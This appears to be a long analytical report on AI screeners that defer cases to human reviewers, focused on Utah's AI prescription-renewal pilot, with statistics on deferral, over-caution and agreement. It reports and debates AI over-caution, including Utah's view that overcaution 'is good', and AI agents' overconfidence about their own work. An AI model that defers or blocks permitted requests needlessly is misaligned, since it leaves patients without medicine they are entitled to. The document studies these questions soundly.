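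In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested both properties by asking models to review finished code changes for 100 difficult programming tasks and estimate the chance that each change worked. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

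| Model | Mean estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Deferring the least confident cases would have been little better than deferring at random. Asking the models to look for bugs before giving their estimates made them less overconfident. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates for successes and failures by about the same amount, so it didn't help to tell them apart. The AUROC rose to 0.57 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, but with only 100 tasks these gains could be due to chance. All three models now have stronger successors. The models were also estimating whether code worked, which is different from whether a command is dangerous.

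Stronger models may be less overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of success before starting tasks in a computer terminal. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2, the best calibrated model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 points.

Agents' overconfidence also varies over the course of a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through long tasks, agents' mean confidence was 77% and their actual success rate was 31%. By the end, their confidence had fallen to 65%, which was closer to the success rate but often came too late to prevent a harmful step. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found overconfidence only in the later stages. The agents' stated confidence did not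 consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. The two papers differ on when agents are most overconfident, so an operator would have to measure overconfidence at the point where the screener decides.

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight fairly small open models could tell if 3,888 brain scan images showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. The images came from patients treated for a brain tumour and from healthy volunteers. On the patients' images, no confidence cut-off brought the error rate of any model's accepted answers down to 5% or less. With a 10% error limit, one model could keep its answers for about 24% of the images, and the others for 2.5% at most.

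One model had an error rate below 5% on the healthy volunteers' images without deferring any, but it missed more than half of the abnormal images from patients. Another had an error rate below 20% on the volunteers' images, also without deferring any, but it missed 96% of the abnormal patient images. The volunteers had no tumours, so neither model could miss one in their images. A test on mostly harmless cases can therefore make a poor screener look both accurate and efficient.

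Models also differ in how uncertain a case must be before they escalate it. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then either act or escalate to a person. The researchers gave the models the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for each kind of case, then used the results to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and above 90% for four other models. If a wrong action is four times as bad as a review, the threshold should be 75% under Chow's rule.

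They then trained one model to compare the costs step by step. It followed Chow's rule almost perfectly, even on a type of prediction it had not trained on. When they took away the accuracy figure, it made the right choice only about 84% of the time. So training can teach a model to apply the rule once it has the probability, but finding the probability is harder.

In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got more hopeful results by giving a model a record of similar past tasks, with its confidence and the outcome each time, before it estimated its confidence on a new one. Across nine benchmarks, this generally separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as generating ten answers and checking whether they agreed. On agent tasks, setting aside the 10% on which the model was least confident raised the success rate among the rest by up to 8.7 percentage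 points.

The method needs graded outcomes. If an operator reviews only deferrals, the record will leave out the confident mistakes that would be most useful for training the model.

### Workload and changes

The deferral rate is a good measure of workload. With 10,000 cases and a rate of 28%, reviewers have 2,800 cases to decide, which takes about 233 hours at five minutes each.

A very low deferral rate can show that a screener is unsafe, given an estimate of how common harmful cases are. If 1% of cases are harmful and a screener that never blocks cases defers only 0.5% of them, at least half of the harmful cases must get through, even if every deferral is correct. A high rate doesn't show that a screener is safe, because it may be deferring the wrong cases.

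A change in the deferral rate can be a sign that the cases or the screener have changed. With 1,000 cases a week and a true rate of 28%, the weekly figure would usually be between about 25% and 31%, so a drop to 22% would be worth investigating. Patients might be healthier, or the company might have changed the model, its instructions or the cut-off. In the experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, two models from the same Qwen family had escalation points of 56% and 81%, so replacing one with the other could change the rate on identical cases.

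An operator can check whether a shift in the deferral rate comes from the screener or the cases by keeping a fixed set of old cases and running them through the current screener. If the rate on the old cases has moved, the screener has changed; otherwise, the new cases are probably different. A steady overall rate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the effects of a stricter screener and an easier mix of cases can cancel out.

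## When is a deferral unnecessary, and how much over-caution is right?

Utah's physicians called 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious. What that implies about the AI depends on how much the physicians knew when they judged each case, because "unnecessary" can mean three things:

- **By outcome:** the case turned out harmless.
- **By the full record:** a reviewer with more information than the screener would have passed the case.
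- **By the same file:** a reviewer with only the screener's information would have passed it.

Metformin, a diabetes drug on Doctronic's list, can be dangerous for patients whose kidneys work poorly. Suppose a patient asks for another 90 days of it. The AI has the patient's answers and past prescriptions, but not the clinic's kidney test results. In each version below, the AI defers and the patient eventually gets the drug.

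| Version | By outcome | By the full record | By the same file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient mentions a kidney problem; the clinic has a recent normal test; patient stays well | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Necessary |
| Patient mentions a kidney problem; the clinic's test shows poor kidney function; patient stays well | Unnecessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| Patient mentions only hay fever; the clinic's test shows poor kidney function; patient falls ill | Necessary | Necessary | Unnecessary |

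When a patient mentions a kidney problem, a careful physician with the same file would also want a test before renewing the prescription. The AI's decision to defer was therefore sound, even if the test turns out to be normal. Preventing the needless deferral would have required access to the clinic's results rather than better reasoning.

In the hay fever version, the AI deferred for a reason unrelated to metformin. The deferral happened to give a physician the chance to find a real danger, but a physician reading the same file would have seen no reason to stop.

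Only the same-file verdict is evidence that the screener judged badly, and only if the reviewer uses the same cut-off. A reviewer and a screener might both put the risk at 2% and still disagree, because the reviewer would tolerate 5% and the screener's cut-off is below 2%. In that case the operator should reconsider the cut-off, since the two risk estimates agree.

The outcome is the hardest of the three to use. If the physician changes the dose, nobody learns how the patient would have done on the original one. Judging deferrals by outcome also makes caution look unnecessary, because most patients who take an unsuitable drug for 90 days come to no obvious harm.

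Utah's physicians judged the recommended renewals on the information the AI had gathered, but the published results don't specify what they knew when they judged the escalations. They may have known more than the AI. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients whose requests the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit with a physician, who could then ask about the missing test. An operator can separate judgments made with and without such extra information by asking the reviewer to record one verdict before contacting the patient and another afterwards.

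### The expected share of unnecessary deferrals

A screener that can't see the kidney test has to act on a probability. Suppose it defers n cases, and their probabilities of being harmful are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. If these probabilities are accurate, the expected number of harmful cases is their sum. Dividing the sum by n gives the average probability of harm among deferred cases, so:

expected over-caution rate = 1 − average probability of harm among deferred cases

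If a miss is 100 times as bad as a review, then under Chow's rule the screener should defer every case with a risk above 1%. Passing a case with a 5% risk is, on average, as bad as five reviews, while deferring it takes only one. Deferring such cases is therefore correct, even though 19 in 20 of the deferrals will turn out to be unnecessary.

The table applies this to 1,000 invented deferrals, with costs measured in reviews. It assumes that the reviewer stops every harmful case.

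| Risk of each case | Deferrals | Harmful | Harmless | Cost of deferring | Expected cost of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 | 588 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 6,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 102 | 898 | 1,000 | 10,200 |

The over-caution rate is 90%, but every one of these deferrals was right. If the operator stopped deferring the cases with risks of 2% and 10%, the over-caution rate would fall to 40%, but the outcome would be worse. The operator would save 900 reviews and let through 42 more harmful cases, which are as bad as 4,200 extra reviews.

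Doctronic could face this temptation. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications after overly cautious decisions. That is reasonable if the physicians who judged those decisions saw only the file the AI saw. If they had more information, they would label a correct deferral at 5% risk "overly cautious" 19 times out of 20, and tuning on those labels would teach the AI to approve such cases.

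The formula doesn't apply to same-file verdicts. A reviewer who reads the same 20 files, sees the same 5% risk and uses the same 1% cut-off would endorse all 20 deferrals. An ideal screener's over-caution rate would therefore be zero when judged on the same files, even if it was 90% when judged on the full record.

The cut-off sets an upper limit on the expected over-caution rate. If every deferred case has a risk above 1%, the average risk is also above 1%, so the expected rate is below 99%. If a miss is only as bad as 10 reviews, the cut-off is 10% and the limit is 90%. A rate well above the limit in a large sample shows that the screener is deferring cases it should pass. A rate below the limit doesn't show that the cut-off is right, because a few very risky cases can raise the average risk.

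The deferrals just above the cut-off are more informative. If the cut-off is a 1% risk of harm, about 99% of them should be harmless. If reviewers find that 30% are harmful, the screener is probably passing cases with similar risks just below the cut-off.

### Two explanations for a rate of 31%

If Utah's physicians judged the escalations by the full record, the 31% implies that escalated cases had, on average, a 69% probability of needing a physician. That is high for a screener that defers anything doubtful.

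One explanation is that clear rules trigger most deferrals. TechTarget lists complications and a need for new laboratory work among the reasons for escalation, and another is a newer prescription with a different dose. A physician would nearly always agree that such a case needs a person. These deferrals can bring the overall rate down to 31% even if the AI is very cautious with everything else.

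The other explanation is that the AI has a high threshold for deferring, so it escalates cases that very probably need a physician and passes those with moderate risk.

The two invented screeners below each receive 1,000 cases, defer 280 and have an over-caution rate of 31%.

| | Screener with clear rules | Screener with a high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deferrals triggered by rules | 180, all necessary | None |
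| Other deferrals | 100, of which 13 necessary | 280, of which 193 necessary |
| Unnecessary deferrals | 87 | 87 |
| Passed cases with a 30% risk | None | 100 |
| Passed cases with a 0.3% risk | 720 | 620 |
| Expected misses | About 2 | About 32 |

The operator can tell them apart by recording the reason for each deferral. Excluding deferrals triggered by rules, the over-caution rate is 87% for the screener with clear rules and still 31% for the one with a high threshold. The operator should also record the risk estimate for each case and compare reviewers' verdicts just above and just below the cut-off. Utah should be able to do this for phase one, since physicians review the recommended renewals as well as the escalations.

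We can partly infer the AI's cut-off for deferral from the May results. If the AI estimates risks accurately and defers every case above a cut-off, the average risk among the cases it passes must be below that cut-off. The first physician questioned 9% of recommended renewals, so the cut-off would have to be above 9%. That is the right policy only if passing a case the physician would question is less than about 11 times as bad as requiring a review. If we count only the 3% of renewals that neither physician accepted, the limit is about 33 times.

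Those costs are plausible if most of the questioned renewals lacked only a routine blood test, but far too low if many of them could have caused serious injury. Alternatively, the AI might have a low cut-off but underestimate the risks because it lacks the patient's records. Comparing its risk estimates with the physicians' verdicts would show whether it underestimates them.

New rules could change the over-caution rate without any change in the AI's judgment. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, have a recent blood test on file and see a physician at about 90 days. Patients who take prednisone long term would see a physician at 60 days and then every three months. The over-caution rate would fall if physicians considered these checks essential and so judged the resulting deferrals appropriate,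 but it would rise if they considered the checks pointless for stable patients.

### Utah's case for over-caution

Utah's AI office called over-caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it, according to TechTarget. In its slides for the medical board, the state described the system as "generally showing overcaution, which is good".

Extra caution is reasonable when a system is new, because nobody yet knows how accurate its risk estimates are and an underestimate usually does more harm than an overestimate. Suppose the operator thinks the true risk is equally likely to match the system's estimate or to be five times as high. The expected risk is then three times the estimate, so a cut-off of 1% for the true risk means deferring whenever the system reports more than about 0.33%. Most of the extra cases deferred will turn out to be harmless, but deferring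 them is still worthwhile until the operator learns whether the estimates are accurate, because an injury to a patient may be permanent and the operator can relax the cut-off later.

Deferrals also produce information, because a physician looks at each one. This advantage is small before phase three, because physicians review every renewal anyway. Deferrals start protecting patients in phase two, once renewals go out without prior approval. In phase one, over-caution is mainly reassuring as a sign of how the AI will behave later.

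The argument assumes that the extra deferrals include some of the cases the AI would otherwise get wrong. But a screener can be over-cautious on easy cases and still miss hard ones. It might defer every patient who reports a mild headache, yet confidently renew a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy for a patient who hasn't mentioned her pregnancy. Lowering the cut-off from 1% to 0.5% would produce more needless deferrals, but it wouldn't catch the pregnant patient if the AI put her risk at 0.1%.

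Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes researchers who made the same point about Utah in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." It also cites data that Doctronic reported to the state and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained, including 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. So despite its general caution, the AI had recommended some renewals that two physicians thought it shouldn't have. These cases don't show that patients were harmed, and Doctronic says there have been no adverse events.

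Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found a similar problem in software. In *Bounded Loops*, they repaired automated checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task properly, until none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work got through. When they then damaged the work in new ways and left the checks unchanged, 23.3% got through, so catching all the familiar faults did not ensure that the checks would catch unfamiliar ones.

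They also proved that if a system adds a second check and requires both to accept, it can't accept more bad work than before, but it can reject more good work. If both checks lack the same laboratory result, the second may add only needless deferrals.

### The cost of needless deferrals

The other objection to Utah's view is that caution can hurt patients too. In MS NOW's *Letting AI process refills is the wrong solution to a pressing problem*, an emergency physician describes a woman in her 60s who had run out of blood pressure medicine days earlier. She couldn't see her doctor for weeks or get anyone to approve the prescription by phone, so she waited four hours in an emergency room for a drug she had taken successfully for five years. The physician opposes Utah's pilot, but the story shows that slow or inaccessible review is itself a risk.

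How much a deferral burdens the patient depends on what happens next. A free video visit the same day is a small inconvenience. A referral back to ordinary care could be a much greater burden, because new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, according to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

This harm should affect the cut-off. Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 reviews, and one in 50 deferred patients gives up and goes without the drug. If going without is as harmful as a miss, the average deferral is as bad as three reviews instead of one. The cut-off then rises from 1% to about 3%. An operator who counts only physicians' time will set the cut-off too low and defer too many patients.

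The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January through September, according to data relayed by Nonalgorithmic, so about three quarters ended some other way. Over-caution can't account for all of these, because patients may also have abandoned requests, failed the identity check or asked for drugs that weren't on the list. The 72% renewal rate reported in May must either cover a narrower group of requests or reflect a pattern that later changed. To measure the harm from deferrals, Utah would need to know how many deferred patients got their medicine elsewhere and how long they waited.

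Needless deferrals also take up reviewers' time and may make them less attentive to the cases that matter. The best way to reduce both problems is to give the screener better information. With a recent kidney test, it would pass some of the metformin cases it now defers and defer some that it now passes.

### Over-triage and under-triage

Trauma surgeons have long accepted some over-caution while setting a strict limit on misses. When ambulance crews report an injured patient, a hospital must decide whether to call its full trauma team. Over-triage means calling the team for a patient who turns out not to have major injuries, and under-triage means not calling it for a patient who has them.

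According to the American Association for the Surgery of Trauma (AAST), the American College of Surgeons' standard is that under-triage should be below 5%. The college sets no acceptable level for over-triage, but it suggests that 25–35% is typical. The same terms apply to ambulance crews' choice of hospital, where under-triage means taking a badly injured patient to a hospital without a trauma center.

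The imbalance reflects the harm a miss can do. The American College of Surgeons cites studies in which patients treated at the highest level of trauma center were 20% less likely to die in hospital and 25% less likely to die within a year than patients at non-trauma hospitals. But AAST cites a study that put the cost of over-triage at more than $130 million, and warns that extreme levels can overwhelm a hospital and harm other patients.

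Over-triage is determined from the full record, after doctors have classified the injuries using scans and examinations that the crew didn't have. Some over-triage is therefore expected even when everyone makes good decisions.

Under-triage and over-triage rates can be hard to compare because trauma specialists use different formulas. Studies of ambulance crews often divide the number of under-triaged patients by all severely injured patients, which gives a miss rate, and the number of over-triaged patients by all patients without severe injuries, which gives a false alarm rate. Hospitals often use the Cribari matrix, which divides the number of under-triaged patients by all patients for whom the hospital didn't call the full team, and the number of over-triaged patients by all those for whom it did. The Cribari under-triage rate corresponds to the harm rate among passes, and the Cribari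 over-triage rate corresponds to the over-caution rate.

The choice greatly changes the estimates from Utah's May results. The estimates are ranges because a renewal can be counted as a miss either when the first physician questioned it or only when neither physician accepted it.

| | Hospital formula | Ambulance formula |
|---|---|---|
| Over-triage | 31% | 11–12% |
| Under-triage | 3–9% | 10–25% |

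With the hospital formula, Utah's over-caution rate falls within the college's typical range, and its under-triage rate might meet the 5% limit. With the ambulance formula, its under-triage rate is at least twice that limit. A missing blood test is also much less serious than a major injury, so Utah shouldn't simply copy the surgeons' numbers.

*Study*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes research on more than 93,000 adults first evaluated at non-trauma centers between 2001 and 2005. Under-triage was 69% and over-triage 53%, against targets at the time of less than 5% and less than 50%. The researchers doubted that trauma systems could meet these targets. The figures are old, but they show that a system can have high rates of over-triage and under-triage at once.

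Some of the American College of Surgeons' newer measures avoid the problem by counting something easier to measure. Its *Field Triage Guidelines Performance Measures* track how many patients who meet the triage criteria reach a trauma center, and whether the hospital gets advance notice. These measures can show that crews follow the criteria, but they can't show how many patients with serious internal injuries the criteria miss, because they leave out patients who met none of them.

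Utah could still copy the practice of pairing a tolerated level of over-caution with a limit on misses. The benchmarks in Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy include the share of eligible requests that the AI approves without modification, which rises when the AI defers less, but they include no limit on misses to balance it. To set one, Utah would also need a way to count misses. Trauma researchers can estimate under-triage because doctors eventually examine patients whom the triage system missed, but a patient whose prescription the AI wrongly renews may not see a doctor for months.

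## What does agreement with human reviewers establish?

Until Utah can count misses, its main evidence that the AI's renewals are safe is that physicians agree with most of them. But agreement is easy to get when most requests are harmless. If reviewers would approve 970 of 1,000 requests, a screener that approves everything agrees with them 97% of the time and catches none of the 30 requests they would stop. A screener that catches all 30 but also defers 50 harmless requests agrees with them only 95% of the time, even though it is much safer.

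### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. *Beyond kappa* explains it as a comparison between how often two raters match and how often they would match if their verdicts were unrelated:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance. For the screener that approves everything, pₒ and pₑ are both 97%, so kappa is 0.

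For Utah, the calculation uses the earlier table of 1,000 requests and the first physician's verdicts:

- The AI and the physician would both let 655 requests through and both stop 193, so pₒ is 84.8%.
- The AI lets through 72.0% of requests and the physician 74.2%. By chance, both would let through 72.0% × 74.2% = 53.4% and both would stop 28.0% × 25.8% = 7.2%, so pₑ is 60.6%.
- Kappa is (0.848 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606), or about 0.61.

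The AI's choices therefore match the physicians' far better than chance. But a kappa of 0.61 can't be interpreted on its own, because kappa also depends on how common the problem cases are. The screener in the next table always defers 75% of the cases that reviewers would stop and 12% of the others, roughly the rates that Utah's results imply.

| Cases reviewers would stop | Overall agreement | Kappa | Agreement on passes | Agreement on deferrals |
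|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.63 | 78% | 86% |
| 25% | 85% | 0.61 | 91% | 68% |
| 10% | 87% | 0.46 | 97% | 41% |
| 5% | 87% | 0.32 | 98.5% | 25% |
| 1% | 88% | 0.09 | 99.7% | 6% |

The screener distinguishes the cases equally well in every row, yet kappa falls from 0.63 to 0.09 while overall agreement rises. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it appears when one outcome is very common or when one rater strongly favours one outcome. A pilot with mostly healthy patients could therefore report a much lower kappa than Utah's even if its screener were equally good.

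Some statisticians regard this as a flaw in kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes their objection that kappa is calculated as if raters were always guessing. Two experts therefore get no credit for correctly recognising that nearly every case is harmless.

In a safety check, a low kappa can be a useful warning. Suppose a screener and a reviewer each stop 30 of 1,000 cases, but never the same ones. They agree on 94% of cases, but kappa is −0.03. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes a similar case in which kappa is negative while two alternative measures stay close to the raw agreement. An operator who switched to one of those alternatives would get a reassuring figure for a screener that stopped none of the 30 cases the reviewer stopped.

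It is better to avoid a single summary figure. Operators should at least report agreement separately for passes and deferrals, as Utah did with its 91% and 69%. Both of these still change with the mix of cases, as the table shows. The FDA recommends publishing the full two-by-two table with a pair of rates that divide by the reviewer's verdicts instead:

- **Positive percent agreement** is the share of cases the reviewer would stop that the screener also stopped. For Utah this is 193 / 258, or 75%.
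- **Negative percent agreement** is the share of cases the reviewer would let through that the screener also let through. For Utah this is 655 / 742, or 88%.

These stay the same in every row of the table. The agency also warns that test A's agreement with test B differs from test B's agreement with test A, so a report should state which one it calculated. Utah's 75% is much closer than its 91% to the kind of measure a safety case needs, although calculating it still means treating the physicians' verdicts as the truth.

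### Reviewers' agreement with each other

Physicians disagree with one another, so perfect agreement with them is an unrealistic benchmark for an AI. The State of Utah used a more realistic one in its slides for the medical board, reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Meeting this benchmark doesn't show that the AI is as good as a physician, because a rater who approves everything can also meet it.

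For example, in the May calculation for 1,000 requests, the AI recommended 720 renewals and the first physician questioned 65. The second physician saw only those 65 and accepted about 43 of them. The top row of this table depends on the assumption that the second physician would have been as strict as the first, questioning 65 in total, if they had read all 720.

| | Second physician accepts | Second physician questions | Total |
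|---|---|---|---|
| First physician accepts | 612 | 43 | 655 |
| First physician questions | 43 | 22 | 65 |
| Total | 655 | 65 | 720 |

The physicians agree with each other on 634 of the 720 renewals, or 88%. The AI recommended all 720, so it agrees with each physician on 655, or 91%. Someone who approved every renewal without reading the files would have the same 91% agreement rate.

If two physicians each question a share q of the renewals, and a share o is questioned by both, they disagree with each other on a share 2(q − o). A rater who approves everything disagrees with each physician on only a share q. When o is less than half of q, that rater agrees with each physician more often than the physicians agree with each other. This is likely if physicians often question different cases.

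The state may have used a different set of cases for its comparison. In a fair comparison, two physicians would separately judge every request, including those the AI escalated, because correct escalations should count in the AI's favor. The physicians' positive percent agreement with each other would then be a useful benchmark for the AI's 75%.

Even on a fair set of cases, equal agreement rates don't mean equally serious mistakes. If an AI and a second physician each disagree with a careful reviewer on 60 of 1,000 renewals, one could still be making more serious mistakes than the other.

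| Disagreement with the reviewer | Second physician | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stops a renewal that the reviewer would approve | 40 | 10 |
| Approves a renewal that needs a routine blood test | 19 | 30 |
| Approves a drug that is dangerous for the patient | 1 | 20 |
| Total disagreements | 60 | 60 |
| Agreement rate | 94% | 94% |

The AI makes 20 times as many dangerous mistakes. Doctronic's risk ratings would help reveal such a difference, but only where the AI and the physician disagreed.

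When a screener and a human reviewer make the same mistakes, they agree more often and the reviewer adds less protection. Suppose each misses 30 of 100 harmful cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss about 9 and both catch about 49, so they agree on about 58, and at least one of them catches about 91. If they miss the same 30, they agree on all 100, but together they catch only 70 because the reviewer catches nothing the screener missed.

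Low agreement doesn't prove that an AI is unsafe either. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau et al., 2025) cites a comparison of K Health's AI with clinicians across 461 virtual urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital. The AI's recommendations matched the clinicians' in only 56.8% of visits, but expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of cases and the clinicians' in 67.1%.

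### Seeing the AI's answer first

How an operator organises the review can also raise agreement. In phase one of Utah's pilot, physicians review renewals that the AI has already recommended. Knowing the AI's recommendation may anchor them, meaning they start from its answer and need a reason to depart from it.

Suppose physicians would question 15% of the recommended renewals if they read the files without knowing the AI's recommendation. If knowing it leads them to accept 40% of those renewals, they question only 9%, and the operator reports 91% agreement instead of 85%. A physician who knows that the AI escalated a file may also be more likely to find a reason for escalating it. Anchoring could therefore inflate the 91%, the 69% and the kappa of 0.61.

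An operator can measure how much the AI's decision anchors reviewers by hiding it in a random half of cases until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. The difference in agreement rates between the two halves estimates the effect. This requires no extra physicians while physicians are already reviewing every case.

### Second reviews of disagreements

Utah's agreement figure rose from 91% to 97% after a second review that covered only the disagreements and so could not lower it. Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this discrepant analysis. They compare a new test with an established one, run a further test on the samples where the two disagree, and recalculate the new test's accuracy. Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, endorses McAdam's earlier demonstration that the practice can greatly inflate estimates of both sensitivity and specificity.

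The second opinion can raise the agreement rate even if it is uninformed. If Doctronic had tossed a coin for each of the 65 questioned renewals, it would have cleared about half of them, and agreement would have risen from 91% to about 95%.

The table of two physicians shows what a complete second review might have found. If the physicians are equally strict, each accepts 91% of the renewals, while 97% are accepted by at least one and 85% by both. The second physician's verdicts could raise the 91% figure, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the operator combines the two sets of verdicts.

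The same thing happens with real laboratory tests. *Field suitability and diagnostic accuracy of the Biocentric® open real-time PCR platform* describes an evaluation in Swaziland of a system that measures the amount of HIV in blood. Experienced technologists retested 15 samples on which the system had disagreed with the reference method at one of the two cut-offs, and the two methods then agreed on 10 of the samples. When the researchers used the new values and kept the original values for all other samples, estimated sensitivity and specificity both rose.

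Disagreements are still worth investigating, since the first physician may have been too strict. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* investigated discrepant results with additional tests but left the original performance figures unchanged.

For operators that want to revise the figures, the FDA describes a design that rechecks all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. For Utah, the second physician could read the 65 questioned renewals and 100 of the 655 accepted ones, chosen at random. If that physician questioned 7 of the 100, the estimate for all 655 would be about 46. The agency cautions that the ordinary formulas for sensitivity and specificity give biased results with this design, so the analysis has to adjust for the sampling.

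### Reviewers with the same file

Utah's physician reviewers judged the AI's recommended renewals on the information it had gathered, so they shared many of its blind spots. Giving them the full record could move the agreement rate in either direction. If the record revealed a danger in 30 of the 655 renewals they had accepted, and a recent normal blood test in 40 of the 65 they had questioned, they might then accept 665 of the 720. The agreement rate would barely change, from 91% to 92%, but 30 of the 55 remaining disagreements would be over dangers that neither the AI nor the physicians had noticed before.

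A stable agreement rate is therefore not evidence that the missing records are irrelevant. To find out whether they matter, an operator would have to compare the verdicts on each case with and without the records.

### The 99.2% study

Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was also an agreement rate. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the results convinced the company's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely and impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

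The study by Hayat and colleagues covered 500 consecutive urgent-care visits in the first week of March 2025. Each patient described their symptoms to the AI in a text chat, and the AI wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a separate note. GPT-4, a language model, compared the two plans and classified them as compatible in 496 visits, or 99.2%.

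People checked some randomly selected pairs of notes while the researchers were developing GPT-4's instructions. The main human review covered only 97 visits in which GPT-4 had found that the leading diagnoses differed. A physician preferred the AI's note in 35 of these, preferred the clinician's in 9, and couldn't decide in 17. In the other 36, the diagnoses were actually the same. The physician could also tell which notes the AI had written because their style was so consistent.

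The rules for a match were generous. GPT-4 was to count two plans as consistent if:

- one plan called for a test before treatment and the other did not, as long as they agreed on the final treatment;
- one plan contained all the key elements of the other and added more;
- one plan was only a phrase or a sentence and the other was longer, as long as the approaches were similar.

These rules favour an AI that writes long plans covering several possible diagnoses, because such plans are likely to include the clinician's treatment. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits. In 19 visits, GPT-4 rated the plans as aligned even though none of the AI's four leading diagnoses matched the clinician's, partly because some clinicians had recorded only a symptom.

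In one published example, a 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. The AI ranked a viral infection as most likely and strep throat third, and suggested an antibiotic if a test confirmed strep. The clinician recorded that the woman's daughter had just had strep, which the AI's note did not mention, and decided to treat the woman for strep. GPT-4 counted the two plans as a match.

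In that case, the clinician's written plan contains little more than a statement that they had reviewed the plan "from intake" with the patient. The intake was apparently the AI's own note, which clinicians received before each visit, so GPT-4 was to some extent comparing the AI's plan with itself. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the note first could have anchored the clinicians, and they recommend testing clinicians who haven't seen it.

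GPT-4 also seems to have erred in the other direction. It rated the plans for a man who had trouble swallowing as inconsistent, although both called for an endoscopy and for continuing medicine to reduce stomach acid. In another mismatch, the AI recommended tests and a scan for a woman with pain in her side, while the clinician advised ibuprofen and watching for further symptoms. The human reviewer preferred the AI's note.

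The study has little relevance to renewals. The most common conditions were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, for which the clinician has to work out what is wrong today, whereas a renewal depends on whether anything has changed since a doctor last prescribed the drug. About half of the patients had two or more chronic conditions, but high blood pressure was the AI's primary diagnosis in only about ten visits.

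The rule about tests matters even more, because a screener has to recognize when a test is needed before renewal. When Utah's physicians questioned a recommended renewal, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Under the study's rules, an AI that would renew now and a physician who would renew after a blood test could count as agreeing.

The study also didn't test whether the AI would hand cases to a person when it should, because every patient saw a clinician. Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* nevertheless presented the results as the first large-scale validation of a fully autonomous AI doctor. Hayat and colleagues, who all own shares in the company, were more careful in the limitations section, writing that the findings "show agreement, not accuracy" because they had not tracked what happened to the patients.

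A study of renewals could avoid most of these problems. Physicians with full records would decide whether to renew or stop for each request, without seeing the AI's answer, and the study would compare their decisions with the AI's. Under the FDA's guidance, an expert panel can set the criteria for a correct decision if no reference standard exists, preferably before the study begins and always independently of the new test's results.

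### Guaranteed agreement

Some researchers have turned agreement with people into a formal target. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, studied language models that judge which of two AI-written answers is better. A cheap model judges first, and if it isn't confident enough, the system escalates to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. The user chooses the level of agreement with people that the system must reach on the cases it does decide:

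P(model's verdict = human verdict | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here λ is the confidence cut-off and α is the share of disagreements the user will tolerate. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, rather than with certainty, because the random sample the system uses to set the cut-off could be unrepresentative.

To choose the confidence cut-off λ for a single model, the method starts with a set of cases that people have already judged, usually about 500. It first counts the disagreements among the cases in which the model is most confident, then calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, allowing for chance. It lowers λ step by step, recalculating the limit each time, and stops before the limit exceeds α.

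For example, suppose α and δ are both 10%. At a strict cut-off, the model decides 200 cases and people disagree with 10 of its verdicts. The observed rate is 5% and the upper limit is about 7.6%, so the cut-off can come down. At a looser cut-off, the model decides 300 cases and people disagree with 27. The observed rate is 9%, but the upper limit is about 11.5%, so this cut-off is too loose.

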